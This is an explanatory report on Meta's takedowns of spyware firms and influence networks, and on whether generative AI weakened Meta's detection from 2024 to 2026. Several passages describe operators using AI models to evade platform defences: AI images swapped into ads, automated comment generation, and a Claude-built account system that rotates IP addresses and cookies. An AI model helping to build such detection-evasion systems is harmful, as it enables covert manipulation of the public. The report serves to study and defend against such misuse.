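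The December 2022 report covered firms that had targeted people in about 200 countries and territories. The Record reported that Meta had removed about 130 accounts linked to Candiru and 250 linked to Quadream, both founded or co-founded by former NSO employees. The firms were using the accounts to test their spyware, and Meta said it had caught them early and had not seen them target any real users. These removals are the best support for the argument for acting early, although a firm that loses its test accounts can create others.

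In the same report, Meta accused an Indian firm, CyberRoot, of targeting lawyers, doctors, activists and clergy. The countries involved included Australia, Angola, Saudi Arabia and Iceland, the same four that Meta had named a year earlier when it described BellTroX's renewed activity. The two firms may have shared clients, or Meta may have attributed some of CyberRoot's work to BellTroX in 2021. The news coverage does not mention the overlap.

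CyberScoop's *Meta details actions against eight spyware firms* lists the firms Meta named in February 2024. Cy4Gate, RCS Labs, IPS Intelligence and Negg Group were Italian. CyberScoop grouped Variston IT, its subsidiary TrueL IT and Mollitiam Industries as Spanish. Protect Electronic Systems was from the United Arab Emirates. According to Dark Reading's *Meta Disrupts 8 Spyware Firms, 3 Fake News Networks*, RCS Labs, which Cy4Gate owned, posed as activists, journalists and young women in Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan and Mongolia to approach people like them. Negg tested its spyware by sending it between its own accounts.

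The surveillance-for-hire chapter of the August 2026 report confirms that Cytrox came back. Meta found several clusters of activity linked to the company, including fake accounts that Cytrox used for tests on Messenger and Instagram. Cytrox was by then a subsidiary of Intellexa, a spyware company under international sanctions. NSO, which Meta had sued in 2019, had also returned.

The chapter adds four firms. The Italian company ASIGINT made a fake version of WhatsApp for iPhones. Meta believed about 200 people, mostly in Italy, may have downloaded it. Bindecy, from Israel, used fake accounts to test spyware for phones. Two Chinese companies, Surfilter and Sinovatio, were testing ways to intercept messages as they crossed the internet. Even if the messages are encrypted, their timing and volume can reveal something about the senders. This kind of spying does not fit the 2021 model well, because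 it can collect many people's traffic at once without approaching any of them.

Even before the 2021 report, Meta had removed dozens of Bluehawk's accounts, and the firm had kept trying to return. The 2026 chapter does not mention Bluehawk, Cobwebs, Cognyte, Black Cube or BellTroX. These firms may have stayed away, or they may have returned unnoticed or under other names. Meta acknowledged that surveillance firms had re-emerged under new names and through subsidiaries after sanctions or lawsuits.

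## What did he say about generative AI in influence operations, and has it held up?

Dvilyanski's only known remarks on generative AI come from a press briefing in May 2024. He said that influence operations were using it but that it had not really affected Meta's ability to detect them. This seems accurate for the networks Meta had caught by then. Influence operations have since come to use AI much more often and for more of their work. Meta maintains that its detection methods still work, but no one, including Meta, knows how many networks it misses.

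### The six networks in the May 2024 report

The briefing presented Meta's report for the first quarter of 2024, which Dvilyanski had co-signed as Head of Threat Investigations. In it, Meta described six influence operations it had newly removed.

| Origin | Target | Accounts removed (Facebook / Instagram) | Followers (Pages / Instagram) | AI use reported | First lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | Bangladesh | 50 / 0 | 3.4 million / none | None | Internal |
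| China | Sikhs worldwide | 37 / 9 | 2,700 / under 100 | Posters, probably | Internal |
| Croatia | Croatia | 104 / 7 | 100 / 150 | Profile photos | Gong, a Croatian NGO |
| Iran | Israel | 22 / 23 | 900 / 3,200 | None | Internal |
| Israel | United States, Canada | 510 / 32 | 500 / 2,000 | Comments, probably | Digital Forensic Research Lab |
| Unknown | Moldova, Madagascar | 1,326 / 1 | 20,000 / 10 | Profile photos | Internal |

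The Israeli network's accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and "concerned" citizens. They commented on the Pages of news organizations and US lawmakers, often linking to the network's own websites about the Israel-Hamas war. Meta's investigators judged that AI had probably written some of the comments. Many had nothing to do with the posts they appeared under, and real users often called them propaganda. Meta traced the network to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv. It banned the firm and sent it a cease-and-desist letter.

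The Chinese network invented an activist movement, Operation K, that called for pro-Sikh protests in Australia and New Zealand. The network shared posters for the movement that were probably AI-generated. Some of its clusters of fake accounts got most of their engagement from one another.

The profile photos in the Croatian and Moldovan cases were made with generative adversarial networks, an older technique that can produce realistic faces of people who do not exist. Meta has seen such photos on fake accounts since 2019.

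These figures show little sign that AI helped anyone find an audience. The Bangladeshi network had by far the largest following, and Meta reported no AI use in it. Some of its Pages used the names of real news organizations, and Meta linked the network to people associated with the Awami League, the governing party at the time. STOIC's network, which posted AI-written comments, apparently had to buy likes and followers from Vietnam.

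### What he told reporters

In Reuters' *Meta identifies networks pushing deceptive content likely generated by AI*, Dvilyanski said several networks had probably used generative AI to create content. He said this had "perhaps" let them work faster or produce more, but "it hasn't really impacted our ability to detect them." In AFP's story in Dawn, he called AI "an exciting space to watch" and said that "so far, we haven't seen a disruptive use" of it by adversaries.

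He was surer of some of these claims than of others. Meta had found operators using AI, although it could only say that the content was "likely" AI-generated. He was guessing that AI gave them speed or volume, but he was much firmer about detection. His remark about "disruptive" use is the hardest to test because he is not quoted defining the word. He may have meant that AI had not broken Meta's defenses, which would repeat his claim about detection, or, more broadly, that it had not transformed how influence operations work.

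At the same briefing, Agranovich said that Meta was not seeing AI "used in terribly sophisticated ways" but that he expected the networks to keep changing their tactics as the technology changed. Quartz (2024), citing Bloomberg, gives a slightly different version of the quotation that starts with "Right now". Both men were describing what Meta had seen by May 2024, and neither predicted that AI would stay unimportant, so their remarks can become outdated without having been wrong.

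### How much the detection claim shows

When Dvilyanski said that Meta could still detect "them", he was talking about the networks in the report, which Meta had already detected. If AI had helped another network stay hidden, it would not have been in the report, and he could have said the same thing. The six networks might have been six out of seven or six out of sixty. To show that AI had made no difference, Meta would have needed to estimate how many networks it missed before and after operators adopted AI, and the report includes no such estimate.

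Meta also had help finding some of the networks it caught. The Digital Forensic Research Lab had written about suspicious accounts on X, which led Meta's investigators to STOIC's accounts on Facebook and Instagram and started the investigation that exposed the whole operation. Meta's automated systems had already been disabling many of those accounts as fake, but the operators kept replacing them, probably with accounts from businesses that create them in bulk. Nothing suggests that Meta needed outside help because the comments were written by AI. In the August 2024 report, which Dvilyanski also signed, Meta credited the French newspaper Le Monde and the FBI with the first leads on two Russian networks.

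Meta has responded to worries about AI by saying that it already judges accounts by their behavior. In December 2025, it gave rapid friend requests and coordinated actions between accounts as examples of what it looks for. The Bangladeshi network had a behavioral pattern that better-written posts would not have hidden. It posted in regular shifts between 07:00 and 21:00 GMT, with noticeably fewer posts on Fridays, which are part of the weekend in Bangladesh.

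This is a good reason to expect that AI-written text alone would not defeat Meta's methods, but it does not show how many networks those methods miss, with or without AI. The reasoning is also weaker if operators use AI to control what their accounts do as well as what they post, as some were trying to do by 2026.

### Doppelganger and the "incremental" gains

The August 2024 report concluded that generative AI gave operators "only incremental productivity and content-generation gains". It stated as a finding what Dvilyanski had earlier qualified with "perhaps", but it contains no measurements to support the word "incremental".

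One of its examples was a Russian network that ran fictitious news websites, including a supposedly British one called Euro Top News. The operators probably used AI to summarize real articles so that the copies looked original, and they posted videos with AI-generated newsreaders on YouTube. About 300 accounts followed the network's Facebook Pages.

Doppelganger is a better test of the detection claim because its operators used AI to try to get past Meta's defenses. The campaign mainly tries to weaken support for Ukraine. Meta first reported on it in September 2022 and attributed it to two Russian companies that December. Meta persistently blocked the operators, and by April 2024 they had stopped trying to post links to their imitation news sites on its apps. They were also breaking up words in their ads to avoid detection, such as "U. kr. ai. n. e", which made the ads barely legible.

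By August they were posting links again, though less often, and had started using AI-generated images. Software can recognize a picture it has already blocked, so using a new picture for each ad might avoid detection. In one ad aimed at France, the operators asked what happens if you escape from stress with a glass of wine. They submitted it several times with different pictures of a wine glass, probably made by AI. The link led to a fake copy of the magazine *Sciences Humaines*, where an article claimed that the French were drinking too much because of President Macron's alleged plans to send soldiers to Ukraine. Meta blocked the ad before anyone saw it.

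Here the operators used AI directly against Meta's detection systems and failed, so this case supports Dvilyanski's claim more strongly than STOIC does. But Doppelganger was fairly easy to catch. Its operators were noisy and careless, sometimes forgetting to include the link that their ad told people to click. Meta's teams had also been studying them for almost two years and had removed more than 5,000 of their accounts and Pages since May alone. A new and patient network would be harder to find.

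### From some networks to all of them

The December 2025 report still supported Dvilyanski's view. Meta had "yet to see AI enable a step change" in operators' ability to evade detection. Many of the networks it disrupted were by then at least trying out AI, which could do work that once required writers, translators and cartoonists. Meta had not seen this make operations more successful, because it was still catching them early. That reasoning again leaves out any networks Meta did not catch.

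Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report*, published in March 2026, described a more ambitious use of AI. The Pakistani military's public relations wing had run a network of invented journalists, activists and ordinary people from Balochistan, a province of Pakistan, to promote the central government. The operators used AI to pick targets, write in English and Urdu, and produce realistic video of the invented journalists. About 64,000 accounts followed the network's Pages. Meta began investigating after reviewing information from another company in the industry.

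In August 2026, Meta said that every influence operation in its latest report had used some form of generative AI. In the May 2024 report, four of the six operations had, even counting AI-generated profile photos.

The change is clearest when STOIC's network is compared with another commercial operation from Israel, which Meta described in August 2026 and did not link to STOIC. The newer operation used a system its operators called "Mother-Child", which connected its accounts to an AI company's service and automatically produced comments that fit the posts they appeared under. The comments were meant to make the network's main accounts look popular so that more people would see them. Meta removed 1,044 Instagram accounts and 215 Facebook accounts. About 248,000 accounts, some of them possibly fake, had followed the network on Instagram, compared with 2,000 for STOIC's. Even so, "incremental"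 is too weak a word for the step from stray comments to an automated system, and Agranovich's remark about sophistication no longer describes such networks.

Generative AI did not always bring influence operations a bigger audience. A Russian network invented a think tank called the International Burke Institute and gave its nonexistent analysts matching AI-generated photos, biographies and videos. The network spent about $6,400 on ads, but only about 200 accounts followed its Pages and another 200 followed its Instagram accounts. Meta found the network after reviewing information from OpenAI. OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned a group of Russian ChatGPT accounts for promoting the same institute.

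In its August 2026 report, Meta concluded overall that behavioral detection remained effective against influence operations that use AI. It was more guarded about the future than Dvilyanski had been, and expected the next phase to depend more on scale and speed of adaptation than on the quality of content. It also warned that the defenders' advantage was "likely not indefinite", with AI agents in mind, which can plan and carry out a series of steps on their own. Meta had not yet seen hostile groups use them extensively.

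### Doppelganger's offshoots

The August 2026 report also has a chapter on Doppelganger, which had become cruder by late 2024. The operation ran large numbers of ads with a few words on a picture and no links, and Meta usually blocked them before anyone saw them. The ads stopped for more than a month in late January 2026. They resumed in March, aimed at Hungary before its election, and in late May the operators returned to their usual targets in France and Germany.

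Meanwhile, the organizations behind Doppelganger had started smaller and more varied campaigns. These organizations included the Social Design Agency, a Russian IT and public relations company, and ANO Dialog, a state-linked organization founded by the Moscow city government. Before Armenia's parliamentary election in June 2026, ANO Dialog ran a network promoting the Strong Armenia party and the billionaire Samvel Karapetyan. One of its personas, probably AI-generated, was Ani, a 25-year-old who supposedly split her time between Berlin and Yerevan and offered honest opinions about Armenia. The network also used AI to make videos that matched its personas' profile photos. Its Pages had about 9,600 followers and its Instagram accounts about 10,400.

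In a second campaign, which relied on opinion polls, ANO Dialog asked people leading questions and then advertised the answers as trustworthy statistics. In Moldova, it advertised them under the name of a fictitious research institute. In the United States, it placed flattering coverage of the Russian presidential representative Kirill Dmitriev on websites that publish articles for money, while surveying Americans' opinions of him.

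Meta argues that constant pressure forces the operators to change and makes their campaigns worse. That fits the illegible ads of 2024 but fits the Armenian network less well, since its personas took more care to create than anything Meta had described in Doppelganger's ads. The pressure may have moved the operators from methods that Meta could block automatically to ones that are harder to spot.

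### What AI companies saw

AI companies can see operators preparing their material, which Meta usually cannot, but they cannot follow it after it is published. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. Compared with these operations, Dvilyanski's guess about volume looks too cautious. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites.

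Most of the content Anthropic found attracted little or no interest from real people. The company rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories for how far an operation spreads, starting with a single community on a single platform. It put LKM's operation in Category Two because nothing suggested the operation had spread beyond its own websites and social media accounts. A Russian-run operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four, but it had a radio station to broadcast its material. OpenAI gave a Category One rating to a network it suspected of ties to Chinese influence efforts.

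The LKM case also supports Meta's argument about behavior. Claude had adjusted the tone of the articles for different audiences, but on September 11, 2025, the sites published nearly identical stories about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another, which exposed the connection between them.

In another, less reassuring case from Anthropic, an Istanbul technology company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used Claude to build a system for manipulating Malaysian politics with about a thousand fake accounts on X. The system made new accounts behave like ordinary ones for a while before using them, and regularly changed their IP addresses and cookies, which platforms can use to connect accounts. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of accounts whose users asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. In both cases, AI helped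 shape the behavior that investigators look for. Neither case shows that the accounts escaped detection because of it, and Anthropic saw no evidence that the Malaysian operation had reached real communities.

Some evidence also suggests that a single company can miss much of an operation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that a person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same person had used it to edit status reports on a much wider set of covert operations. OpenAI inferred from these reports that there was a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different companies' models for different parts of their work, so each company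 may see only part of it.

One outside group, the contractor Two Six Technologies, trained software to find influence accounts on X that nobody had yet attributed, and studied pro-Russian and pro-Chinese ones from 2024 to 2026. In *More sophistication, less slop*, the company concluded that operators were using AI for images and translation, and that influence operations were evolving partly to avoid the platforms' bot detection. It offers its full report only on request, so the findings are hard to assess. A similar study of Facebook and Instagram would be the most direct test of what Dvilyanski said about detection, but it would probably need data that only Meta has.
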